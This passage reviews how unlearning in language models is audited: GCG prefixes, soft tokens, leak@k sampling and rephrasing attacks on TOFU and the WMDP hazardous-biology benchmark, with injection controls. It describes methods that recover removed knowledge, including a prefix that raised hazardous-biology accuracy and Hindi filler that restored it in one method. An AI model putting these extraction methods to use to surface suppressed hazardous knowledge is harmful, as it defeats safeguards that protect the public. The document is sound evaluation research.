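A more recent GCG test comes from Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*. BLADE trains the model to be uncertain about forgotten text. For each token in the forget set, its loss is

max(0, 0.7 · ln V − H)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the loss reaches zero once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among some 3,800 tokens. Training then leaves that token alone. Before each forgetting step, the method also repairs damage on the retain set.

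Toufikuzzaman and colleagues attacked eight unlearning methods on TOFU, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They optimised 20-token suffixes for 200 steps with the correct answer as the target output, then scored 25 questions, counting a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L was at least 0.5. BLADE leaked on 0%, 8% and 8% of the questions after forgetting two, ten and twenty authors respectively. The rates were 28%, 28% and 16% for SimNPO, 20%, 32% and 12% for NPO, and 16%, 12% and 12% for RMU. PDU, a 2025 method that also enforces a limit on damage to the retain set, did about as well as BLADE.

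With 25 questions and one random seed, each question is worth four percentage points, so many of these differences mean little. A larger problem appears when the average ROUGE-L after the attack is set beside the scores that the same study reports for plain questions:

| Method | 2 authors: plain question | 2 authors: GCG | 20 authors: plain question | 20 authors: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
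| NPO | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| PDU | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| BLADE | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Retrained model | 0.41 | Not reported | 0.38 | Not reported |

For SimNPO, the attack made the model's answers much worse, with the score falling from 0.73 to 0.34. The plain score covers the whole forget set and five seeds, but that difference can hardly account for so large a fall. The suffix seems to have disrupted a model that would have answered correctly without it. Two fixed, handwritten prompts, one of which tells the model not to apologise, succeeded on 50% to 55% of questions with SimNPO. That is about two to three times the rate of GCG.

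One likely reason the attack does worse than the plain question is the length of its target output. TOFU answers are often whole sentences, and Cherepanova and Zou's success rates fell steeply for long targets, even with five times as many steps. Low success rates from such a weak attack are almost no evidence that an unlearning method resists attacks. The scores after GCG are also mostly below those of the retrained model on plain questions, so they show no recovery beyond what a model with no knowledge of the authors would achieve.

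BLADE's design is another reason its zero out of 25 proves little about erasure. BLADE freezes the base model's weights and trains only small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters. Switching the adapters off brings back the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list as a practical benefit. Everything the model knew about the two authors was therefore still in the frozen weights when GCG failed to elicit it.

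## Does a successful prefix show that the knowledge was still there?

The adapted GCG prefix raised the RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%. Łucki and colleagues argue in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that an attack that leaves the weights unchanged can only reach knowledge the weights still hold. By that argument, any successful prefix shows that unlearning did not remove all of the knowledge.

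However, a prefix can itself carry information. Suppose a prefix makes an unlearned model name the invented novelist's genre as "historical fiction". The model may have stored the fact all along, and the prefix may have removed whatever kept it out of the reply. But the prefix may instead have supplied the answer, for instance by containing the token "historical", which is called information injection. Or the prefix may have made the model better at taking the test, so that it reads the options properly and picks the genre that best suits the novelist's name. Only the first explanation means that the fact survived unlearning.

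### Could a 100-token prefix hold the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that injection could explain the RMU result, and they support this by counting bits. Specifying one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The benchmark has about 1,300 biology questions, and with the prefix the model gets about 55% of them right:

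1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The prefix has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000:

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prefix is therefore just long enough to encode all the correct answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the prefix reactivated knowledge or introduced it. The objection also applies to the newer *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which includes the same attack with five questions and a prefix of over 100 tokens.

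The following assessment of their count is analysis, not a published result. To begin with, 1,430 bits is too high because guessing supplies part of the score. If the prefix held the answers to 490 of the 1,273 questions and the model guessed the rest, it would already score 53.9%, and 490 answers take only 980 bits. An ideal code, which may let errors fall on any question, needs even less. With an error rate of 0.461, information theory gives the minimum as

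2 − H(0.461) − 0.461 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.27 bits per question

where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability. For the whole benchmark this is about 350 bits. The correction helps Feng and colleagues, because the prefix then has several times the capacity it needs.

But a prefix with enough capacity to hold the answers doesn't guarantee that the model can use them. The model would have to work out which part of the string belongs to the current question and turn it into a letter, which it was never trained to do. Feng and colleagues point out that language models are universal approximators, but the theorem behind this concerns what a transformer can compute when its weights can be chosen. Here the weights are fixed, and the tester chooses only the prefix.

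Experiments suggest that the usable capacity of ordinary tokens is much lower. A 20-token prompt can hold about 300 bits, but Cherepanova and Zou could almost never find one that made a model print a random token string. Printing one fixed string should be easier than looking up a different answer for each of a thousand questions.

How the search works matters even more, because it scored its prefixes on only six questions, whose answer letters amount to 12 bits. Choosing the best of 24 finished prefixes by their test scores would add at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Any other information about the answers must have come from the two models the search used, the unlearned model and the base model. If it came from the unlearned model, that model still had the knowledge. Information from the base model had to pass through the comparison of activations, which covered only the text of the same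 six questions. Through that comparison, a prefix could pick up how the base model handles biology questions in general, but it is hard to see how it could pick up the specific answers to 300 other questions. A tester could rule out the base model as a source by dropping the comparison, though that would probably weaken the search.

### Where injection clearly happens

Injection is a much bigger problem with soft tokens. A soft token is a list of numbers that the tester feeds into the model in place of a token's embedding and adjusts by gradient descent. It need not match any real token. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) made models print random strings of characters that could not have been in the training data. A single soft token was enough to produce 150 characters. With 94 possibilities for each character,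 that is about 980 bits, whereas an ordinary token can hold only about 15.

They also tested a control that most studies of token strings lack: the original Llama 2 model, which had never seen TOFU's invented authors. For each TOFU question, they counted how many soft tokens it took to force the correct answer from each model. The average was 2.95 for the model trained on TOFU, between 3.06 and 3.40 for the versions produced by seven unlearning methods, and 3.07 for the original model. None of the differences was statistically significant. Without the original model, the similar figures for the trained and unlearned versions would have looked like proof that unlearning had failed.

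Chen, Xu and colleagues did not repeat this with ordinary tokens. They suggest that ordinary tokens may suit audits better because they are weaker, but leave the question open. Their result is still a reason for caution about a prefix optimised on one question with the answer as its target output, because such a search can succeed by finding a prefix that spells out the answer. It has little bearing on a universal prefix tested on held-out questions.

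### A prefix from an overfitted model

Feng and colleagues support their count with an experiment. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, on the biology test questions until it overfitted to them. They then optimised a prefix on this copy, using seven of the questions, and added the prefix to the start of every question they gave the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers. They take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge about the forget set.

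Better elicitation could also explain the rise. The original model had unlearned nothing, and 39.9% may understate its knowledge. A small chat model can score low because it picks one letter too often or handles the format badly, and a prefix that fixes this would raise the score without containing any biology. The overfitted copy had learned the answers to the other questions, but if the search scored prefixes on only seven questions, there was no obvious way for the other answers to get into the prefix.

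Feng and colleagues report no control that would show whether the prefix injects answers or improves test-taking. The simplest control would be to optimise a prefix on the original model with the same seven questions. If that prefix also added 14 points, the overfitted copy's extra knowledge would have contributed nothing to the gain. A more decisive control would be to train the copy on shuffled answers. A prefix that injects answers should then push the original model towards the wrong letters, while one that improves test-taking should still raise its score.

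Even if the gain came entirely from better elicitation, it would complicate the RMU result, because it shows that a prefix can add 14 points to a model's accuracy without reversing any unlearning. The adapted prefix closed 70% of the gap between the RMU model and the base model, but Łucki and colleagues measured the base model without a prefix. If a prefix had raised the base model from 64.4% to 70%, for example, the adapted prefix would have closed only 60% of the gap. The correction may be small for that model, but nobody has measured it.

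### Patterns that carry over to new questions

A prefix can succeed on held-out questions by using a pattern they share with the search questions. Researchers encountered this problem with AutoPrompt. Shin and colleagues interpreted its score on held-out facts as a lower bound on what BERT knew.

In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) questioned that reading, which assumes that training a prompt on Dante's birthplace doesn't help it predict John Donne's. But facts of the same kind often share answers or follow a pattern. In the standard test, 72% of the places whose continent the model must name are in Antarctica, and a manufacturer's name often appears in the name of its product. A simple classifier given only the training facts, without a language model, predicted 24.6% of the test facts.

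To see whether optimised prompts use such patterns, Zhong and colleagues replaced BERT's token embeddings with random numbers, which removes the model's learned information about individual words. AutoPrompt still found prompts that produced some correct answers. On the ordinary BERT, its prompt for the office a person held produced "bishop" every time. When Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, AutoPrompt got no correct answers, but their own soft-token search still got some.

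They then split the test facts by whether a model could predict them from the training facts. AutoPrompt beat handwritten prompts by 26.7 percentage points on the predictable facts (68.2% against 41.5%), but by only 2.4 on the rest (26.7% against 24.3%). Most of its apparent success in finding hidden knowledge therefore came from facts that could be guessed from the training data.

A prefix for an unlearned model usually has far fewer examples to learn from than AutoPrompt, which used up to 1,000 facts for each kind of question. Łucki and colleagues used six questions. From six questions, a prefix can learn little more than a preference for one letter or a general way of choosing among the options. A preference for one letter can't produce 53.9% accuracy unless that letter is right more than half the time. TOFU may be more vulnerable, because GPT-4 wrote all its fictional authors' profiles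 to a similar plan, and Feng and colleagues found that training a model on questions about some of these authors improved its answers about others.

### Right by letter, wrong in words

How a model gives its answer can affect the test result as much as the prefix does. Instead of scoring WMDP by the letter the model chooses, a tester can compute the average log-probability of each option's text after the question and take the option with the highest average. The tester can also let the model write an answer and check it.

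The scoring methods can disagree about the same model. Suppose the options for the novelist's genre are (A) romance, (B) historical fiction, (C) crime and (D) poetry, and B is correct. With a prefix, the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.40 and the other letters 0.20 each, so its answer counts as correct when scored by letter. But when the question is asked without options, "romance" has a higher average log-probability (−1.2) than "historical fiction" (−2.3), so the answer counts as wrong when scored by text.

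Feng and colleagues found a large disagreement of this kind with the adapted GCG prefix. The RMU model scored 53.9% when graded on its answer letter, but only 26.3% when graded on its open-ended generation. They argue that the attack may have improved only multiple-choice accuracy, and so may overstate what the model knows.

The 26.3% is hard to interpret because the paper describes the measure unclearly. The main text refers to checking what the model writes, but a graph caption uses a name close to that of the text-probability method. If the model chose among four texts, 26.3% is about what guessing would produce. If it wrote freely, guessing would produce far less, and 26.3% could be a substantial recovery. The paper does describe the improvement from the prefix as small.

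The 300 extra correct answers in the letter score are too many to be luck. The simplest explanation is that recognising the right option takes less knowledge than producing it, which fits the earlier finding that the revived model wrote fluent answers that were often wrong. The written answers matter more to a developer who fears that someone will use the model to learn dangerous biology. But if the developer wants no trace of the content to remain, a rise in the letter score is enough to cause concern, provided a retrained model doesn't show the same rise.

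### The adversarial compression ratio

Another way to limit injection is to require that the prompt be shorter than the text it draws out. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) as

ACR = number of tokens in the target output / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

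The model must print the target exactly under greedy decoding. In the experiments, a target counts as memorised if the ratio of its length to the prompt's length, in tokens, is above 1. If a six-token prompt makes a model print the 24-token opening sentence of a novel, the ratio is 4, so the sentence counts as memorised. If a 12-token sentence from a recent news story needs a 15-token prompt, the ratio is 0.8, so the sentence does not count as memorised.

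To find a short prompt, the search begins with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. If the model prints the target, the search starts again with one fewer token. If the model doesn't, the search adds five tokens and allows 20% more steps. The result is an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt, so a weak search makes the ratio too low. Schwarzschild and colleagues also replaced GCG with a random search that needs no gradients. It performed slightly worse but showed the same overall pattern.

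A ratio above 1 does not, in principle, prove memorisation, because ordinary sentences are predictable and a model needs less information to produce them than their length suggests. At an average loss of 2.3 nats per token, a 12-token sentence takes about 40 bits to specify, which three perfectly chosen tokens could hold. Prompts such as "count from 1 to 1000" also produce long outputs that nobody would call memorised.

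Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore tested targets that their models could not have memorised: 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, and sentences from news articles published after the models' training. The search found no prompt shorter than its target in either group. By the same measure, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised almost half of the famous quotations tested. False positives therefore seem rare on these models when the prompt is used on its own.

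The measure can also detect content that ordinary questions miss. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on TOFU and then used gradient ascent to remove 5% of the data. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of the removed answers exactly, but a considerable share of them still had a ratio above 1.

When Feng and colleagues applied the method to WMDP, its verdict depended on the format of the answer. They compared the base model Zephyr with its RMU and NPO versions on the first 100 questions in each subject, looking for the shortest suffix that produced the right answer:

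| What the model must do | Optimised tokens | RMU against base model | NPO against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the correct letter to the other three | 5 | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer |
| Prefer the correct answer to every other token in the vocabulary | 5 | Many fewer | Many fewer |
| Write out the correct answer | 20 | Fewer | More |

By the first format, neither method removed much; by the second, both did well; and by the third, NPO made the answers easier to extract than before. But on biology, the median ratio for written answers was 2.50 for the base model, 1.25 for RMU and 1.58 for NPO, so by this measure NPO made extraction harder. Both results can be true if the NPO model produced more of the answers within 20 tokens but typically needed a longer suffix.

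The success rates in this experiment are weak evidence about knowledge. A new five-token suffix for each question can probably push a model towards one of four letters whether or not it knows the answer. Twenty tokens can often make a model produce a short text, as Cherepanova and Zou showed with sentences unrelated to unlearning. The question is also part of the prompt and may give away some of the answer, so a ratio above 1 is weaker evidence here than when a model prints a quotation from a few tokens alone. Chemistry provides a partial control for the medians, because none of the models had unlearned it. The chemistry median was 1.67 for both the base and the RMU model, and 1.57 for the NPO model trained to forget biology. The effect of unlearning biology was therefore mostly specific to biology.

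### The same search on a model that never learned

Each explanation of a successful prefix predicts a different pattern of results:

| Explanation | Held-out questions | Same search on a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| The prefix reactivates stored knowledge | Score rises | No comparable rise |
| The prefix contains specific answers | No rise | Score rises on the search questions |
| The prefix improves test-taking or guessing | Score rises | Score rises |

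Held-out questions can distinguish the first explanation from the second, but only the retrained model can distinguish it from the third. The tester should run the whole search again on the retrained model instead of reusing the finished prefix, because a prefix fitted to one model may work less well on another, even if the two know equally little.

Suppose that a search recovers 40% of the removed answers from an unlearned model, and that the same search recovers 35% from the retrained model. The 40% looked like a serious failure of unlearning, but the retrained model never saw those answers, so only five points of it could reflect surviving knowledge. With 100 questions for each model, the standard error of the difference is

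√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) ≈ 0.068

so the true difference could easily be zero. If the retrained model had given 5%, the same 40% would be strong evidence that the knowledge survived. A base model that reaches 90% shows how far apart the two cases are:

| Unlearned | Retrained | Base | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 90% | (40 − 35)/(90 − 35) = 9% |
| 40% | 5% | 90% | (40 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 41% |

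Comparing an unlearned model with only one retrained model may not be enough when the difference between them is small. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small models invented facts and built more than one retrained model as a reference. For about one fact in ten, the loss differed between these references by 0.93 or more, which is a factor of at least 2.5 in probability. An unlearned model that differs from one reference by this amount may differ no more than another retrained model would.

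For WMDP, the obstacle has been the cost of training a large model on data without hazardous biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) may offer a way around this, since it released some models trained on data filtered to remove such material and others trained on the unfiltered data. A tester could apply unlearning to an unfiltered model, then run the same adversarial search on that model and a filtered one. The filtered model would be an approximate reference, because a filter can miss relevant text or remove harmless text.

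### Facts that no model has learned

A tester who has no retrained model can use targets that the model never saw. For TOFU, the tester would invent more authors of the same kind, write questions and answers about them, and run the same search. If the search "recovers" 35% of these answers, a 40% rate on the forgotten authors is little evidence that the model still had the knowledge.

Yang and Yeung use such never-learned facts in a test that needs no adversarial search. For each forgotten fact, they measure how far the model's loss is from what it was before the model learned any of the facts, and they do the same for the never-learned facts. If a forgotten fact is still unusually easy for the model to predict, that suggests some knowledge of it survives. In a final check, the test rejected all 45 models that still held the facts and accepted 44 of 45 retrained models.

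The number of never-learned facts limits what this kind of test can detect. With four forgotten facts and four never-learned ones, there are 70 ways to divide the eight ranks between the groups, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance once in 70 times. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 candidate models at once and needed a result rarer than one in 400, so a test of this size could not have rejected any model. With the same four forgotten facts and 16 never-learned ones, the most extreme result would occur by chance once in 4,845 times. Adding a fact to their test requires only a few forward passes, but adding one to a prefix test may require a whole search unless the prefix is universal.

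One limit of the method is that it rejected every candidate on TOFU, which Yang and Yeung attribute to a never-learned level that the candidates could not reach. The comparison also needs new wordings. In their results, some models matched the retrained reference on wordings used in training or unlearning, but on other wordings their loss was on average 2.82 lower for the forgotten facts than for never-learned facts, so they still held knowledge that the familiar wordings did not reveal.

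### Stating what the test supplied

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for these tests. A test should put as little information into the model as possible, and it should cover the ways people will use the model. To follow the first principle, they recommend that researchers disclose an injection budget and keep every attack within it. They acknowledge that counting bits is a rough way to measure this budget.

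Prefix length alone would be a poor budget, for the same reasons that weaken their own count. A fuller statement of the budget would include how many questions the search used, how many prefixes the tester compared on the test set, and whether the correct answers or the base model influenced the search. It would show a large difference between REBEL, whose rewriting model receives the correct answer to every question, and a universal prefix with the same success rate.

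A search that never uses the answer has the least room to put that answer into the prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues attacked the Harry Potter model with strings optimised only to make it reply in the affirmative. With these strings, the original Llama 2 answered 57% of questions correctly and the unlearned version answered 50%. The search could not have chosen tokens because they fit the answer, so this is better evidence of surviving knowledge than making a model produce a sentence the search was given. Testing a model never trained on the books would still help show how many answers come from the question alone.

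The budget can also vary within one study. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes tests that add paragraphs from Wikipedia, the retain set or the forget set to the prompt. The most extreme test adds questions from the forget test set. If accuracy recovers with a Wikipedia paragraph on an unrelated subject, the paragraph is very unlikely to have supplied the answers. If it recovers only with text from the forget set, the model may have learned the answers from the prompt. Such a recovery may still matter in practice, because the extreme case imitates a user who already knows part of a hazardous subject and wants to learn more.

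For the second principle, Feng and colleagues recommend a table showing how much leaks in each of several answer formats. A prefix that raises the letter score, the text score and the share of correct written answers is more convincing than one that raises only the letter score, provided the retrained model shows no similar rise. They also recommend memorisation measures such as ACR as a strict additional test. If a removed passage still counts as memorised, they would conclude that unlearning had failed, but they regard a negative result as inconclusive.

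## What does a failed search show?

Suppose a tester runs GCG on an unlearned model and finds no prefix that brings back the invented novelist's genre. This shows only that the strings the search scored don't work, and those are perhaps 256,000 out of about 10⁹⁰. The developer would like to conclude that no prompt works, but that claim covers every string the model accepts, and a single working prefix would refute it.

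The loss shows the same asymmetry. If L_min is the lowest loss that any prefix of a given length can reach, and L_found is the lowest that the search reached, then

L_min ≤ L_found

More searching can only lower the right-hand side. It can never establish that L_min lies above some safe value.

A failure can still be evidence, depending on how often the search succeeds when the content is there. Call this rate the search's sensitivity, s. Suppose that the tester starts out thinking it equally likely that the content is gone or still there, and that the search never succeeds when it is gone. After a failure, the probability that the content is still there is

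(1 − s) / (2 − s)

This is 9% if s = 0.9, so the tester has learned a lot from the failure, but 47% if s = 0.1, which is hardly different from the 50% before the test. Published tests rarely report s, and it can be low for several reasons.

### How a search misses content that remains

A search may fail because the optimiser is too weak for its target, as GCG probably was for whole-sentence TOFU answers, or because its gradients are uninformative, as they can be after RMU. It may also fail because the string is in the wrong position or the prompt is in the wrong format. Position and format both made a large difference in the attacks on RMU.

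A search can also fail because of where it starts. If a run from a random start succeeds one time in five, a tester who makes a single run will miss the content 80% of the time. The chance that ten independent runs all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The wording of the question can also hide content. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model trained to forget J. K. Rowling, which fails to say who wrote Harry Potter but correctly answers who created the magical world that includes Diagon Alley. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods for failures of this kind. For the forgotten question "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", they also reworded the question, replaced the name with "Charles Philip Arthur George", asked who Prince William's father is, and asked for the son's birthday. The models consistently forgot such related questions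 less thoroughly than the original ones. Not every right answer is a leak, though, because a model can learn who Prince William's father is from texts that never mention the forgotten question.

Finally, the tester may read only one reply to each prompt. A model that samples its tokens at random can give a wrong answer on one attempt and the right answer to the same prompt on the next.

### Replaying an old prefix

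A tester can take a prefix that works on the base model and try it on the unlearned model. If it still works, that is useful evidence that the content remains, since the search could not have fitted the prefix to the unlearned model. A failure is much harder to interpret, because unlearning changes the weights, and a prefix tuned to the old weights may stop working even if the content is still in the model.

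Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing*, measured how well prefixes survive such changes (this is a different group from those behind the other Chen papers above). Their aim was to detect whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another. They asked a model to pick a random letter from a to z, and searched for 500 prefixes, each meant to make it pick one particular letter. Then they trained the model further and replayed the prefixes. A prefix counted as working if its letter was the most probable of the 26, so about 19 of the 500 would work by chance. The study reports p-values, and working back through its binomial formula gives these counts for prefixes found with gradients:

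| Model | After GSM8K (school mathematics) | After Dolly (general instructions) | After Alpaca (general instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 271 | 37 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 118 | 35 | 57 |
| Phi-4-mini | More than 300 | 142 | 226 |

The mathematics training was light, with 100 steps at a low learning rate. The other two training runs made three or four passes over their data at 20 times that rate. None of this training was meant to remove anything, yet 463 of Llama's 500 prefixes no longer worked after the Dolly training.

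These strings were probably more fragile than ordinary GCG strings. Chen and colleagues wanted strings that would identify one family of models, so they rewarded prefixes for failing on an unrelated model. Without this reward, some sets of prefixes also worked on the unrelated Mistral-7B more often than chance would allow. Picking a letter is also a different task from recalling a fact. So although the counts show that ordinary training is enough to break most of these prefixes, they don't predict how many would survive a given unlearning method.

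How well suffixes transfer to an unlearned model depends on the unlearning method. The suffixes that Yuan and colleagues found on the base model worked well on NPO models. They gained little on AdvNPO models, which are trained to resist such attacks, however many steps the search had taken. Suffixes optimised on the AdvNPO models themselves did better. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models are safer when attackers can't see their parameters. The result also means that a test using only the base model's suffixes would have made AdvNPO's unlearning look more thorough than it is.

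The remedy is to rerun the search on the unlearned model. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) does this to test whether toxic behaviour can return. Its search optimises prefixes, scoring them by how closely the unlearned model's activations match those of a reference model.

A tester who can only replay the prefix should add a control by training a copy of the base model on harmless text, with the same learning rate and about as many steps as the unlearning, and replaying the prefix on that copy. If the prefix fails there too, its failure on the unlearned model doesn't show whether that model has forgotten anything.

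### One reply or two hundred

Suppose that a prompt draws out the forgotten answer with probability 0.005 each time the software samples a reply. A tester who reads one reply sees a leak 0.5% of the time. The chance of at least one leak in 200 independent replies is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The tester would need 598 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a leak. Greedy decoding gives the same reply every time, so it might never reveal the leak.

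The leak@k score of Reisizadeh and colleagues, which takes the best of k replies to each question, measures this effect. Drawing just k replies would give a noisy estimate, so they draw n = 200 replies per question and average over every possible choice of k among them. If replies are either leaks or not, and c of the n replies leak, the estimated chance of at least one leak in k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

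where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one leak in 200 replies, this gives 0.5% for k = 1, 5% for k = 10 and 64% for k = 128.

They applied this to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that had to forget 20 TOFU authors. A second model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer, and the software sampled from the full distribution at the standard temperature. The figures are the average shares of questions with at least one leak in k replies:

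| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten authors, also "leaks" on 62.2% of the questions within 128 replies, through lucky guesses and perhaps errors by the judge. NPO's 74.5% is therefore only 12 points higher than the rate for a model that never learned the answers. Two newer methods, BLUR-NPO and LoUK, leak less often than the retrained model at every k in the table.

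One value of k is not enough to compare methods. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single reply, but more often in 128. A tester who stopped at 16 replies would have picked LoUK, the method that leaks more under persistent questioning. This is an exception, since Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the ranking of methods as stable across k in almost all cases.

LoUK's figures also show that leaks are spread unevenly across questions. If every question leaked at the average rate of 4.9% per reply, 128 replies would expose 99.8% of the questions. The actual share was 60.2%, so some questions leak often while others leak rarely or never. A tester therefore can't tell from the average leak rate which of the removed facts are exposed.

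The sampling settings matter almost as much as the number of replies, k. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage barely rose with k when p was 0.2, even at the standard temperature, but it did rise when p was 1.0, even at a low temperature. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that greedy decoding always passes over an improbable first token of the answer, but once sampling has picked that token, the model gives the rest a high probability. A test with p = 0.2 is therefore little evidence of how much a service that uses p = 1.0 would leak.

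Sampling more replies doesn't help if the model gives the right answer very little probability. On WMDP biology, an NPO version of Zephyr stayed at 26% accuracy no matter how many replies were sampled, and its free-form replies were gibberish. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it in over 90% of cases. They call this over-forgetting. The flat curve doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. On another NPO version of Zephyr, the adapted GCG prefix, which changes the prompt instead of drawing more replies to the same one, recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy.

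RULE, their own method, trains against this test by repeatedly sampling replies from the model during unlearning and adding to the forget set any that leak. Its 4.1% at k = 128 is far below the retrained model's 62.2%, so the model avoids even right answers that a model that never learned the facts would often guess. This protects well against repeated questions, but it doesn't match the behavior of a model that never learned the facts, and it gives no assurance about prompts that RULE did not train on.

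### What zero leaks can bound

When a test finds no leaks, the tester can calculate how high the leak rate might still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 200 clean replies, the limit is about 1.5%. A rate just under this limit would mean nearly 15,000 leaks in a million such requests.

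The limit applies only to tries drawn the same way. Suppose a rewriting model can produce a million versions of a question, all equally likely, and exactly one of them makes the unlearned model give the answer every time. A tester who draws 1,000 versions will miss it 99.9% of the time. The resulting limit of 0.3% is correct, since the true rate is one in a million. But an attacker who finds that one version can reuse it and publish it.

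The formula doesn't apply to the strings scored during a GCG run either. Each string differs from an earlier one by a single token, so 256,000 failures are far from 256,000 independent tries. Even if they were independent, the limit would describe how often the search finds a working string, and a string that works perfectly could still exist. Only whole runs, each from a fresh start, count as independent tries.

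### The verdict changes with the perturbation

Averaging over several kinds of prompt can hide the leak that the tester is looking for. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) provides an unusually clear example. The method leaves all the weights unchanged. When the model reads a question about forgotten content, the software adds a correction to the model's activations in ten layers, moving them away from the stored answer and towards "I don't know". The correction is designed to be close to zero for other questions.

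Zhai and colleagues tested the method with about 11,200 prompts from six families of attack. They counted a leak when the reply contained the key words of the correct answer:

| Prompt | Original model | Retrained model | Nullify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 0.633 | 0.087 | 0.222 |
| Role play | 0.434 | 0.071 | 0.111 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.388 | 0.074 | 0.014 |
| Part of the answer supplied | 0.202 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
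| Several turns of conversation | 0.405 | 0.085 | 0.128 |
| Gap-filling or multiple choice | 0.285 | 0.210 | 0.030 |
| Average of the six | 0.391 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Plain question (separate test) | 0.975 | 0.085 | 0.253 |

On average, Nullify matches the retrained model to three decimal places, but it leaks more in four of the six families, and two and a half times as much under prefix injection. The averages agree because Nullify gives far fewer right answers to prompts with worked examples, gaps or options. The retrained model can score 0.210 on the gap-filling and multiple-choice prompts by guessing alone. Nullify scores only 0.030 there because the correction suppresses guesses too, which doesn't offset a leak elsewhere.

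All six attack families make the original model, which still has all the knowledge, less likely to answer. Its column shows that it gives the answer to 97.5% of plain questions but to only 20% to 63% of the attack prompts. Nullify also leaks most on the plain question. A low score under attack can therefore mean that the attack prevented an answer the model would otherwise have given.

The attacks were fixed templates, so the prefix injection was not an adversarial prefix found by search. Zhai and colleagues state that they did not test attacks adapted to the method, and they acknowledge that it blocks access to answers only while the correction is active. The content is all still in the weights, so the test measures how well the correction hides it, not whether it is gone.

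An average score can also hide a leak on WMDP. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) applied simple prompt changes to models from three base-model families that had been unlearned with eight methods. They rewrote the biology questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed technical terms or replaced them with variables, and put filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before the questions. They did not optimise any of this text against a model.

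One method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), averaged around 30% across the rephrasings, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With Hindi filler it scored 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the base model on the ordinary questions. A tester who had tried everything except the Hindi filler would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The Hindi score is good evidence that the knowledge survived, because nobody chose the filler to fit the answers and it is hard to see how it could contain them. Jang and colleagues don't know why Hindi works, but they suggest that the way the text splits into tokens may disrupt what the model learned during unlearning.

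None of the other methods showed a comparable rise, and Jang and colleagues describe RMU's removal as robust. But the adapted GCG prefix, an optimised string, raised an RMU version of the same base model to 53.9%, even though handwritten changes had failed. Similarly, Hindi filler succeeded on ELM even though other handwritten changes failed.

Their results for RMU also show how the scoring of malformed replies can affect a verdict. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues gave every other reply the guessing score of 25%, and the combined score is

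0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.31

which looks like near-total forgetting. The well-formed replies alone suggest that some knowledge remains, though the model may simply have answered the easier questions in the right format. To check whether the format was hiding knowledge, Jang and colleagues also took the most probable of the four letters for every question. This gave similar results, so a bad format was probably not concealing many right answers.

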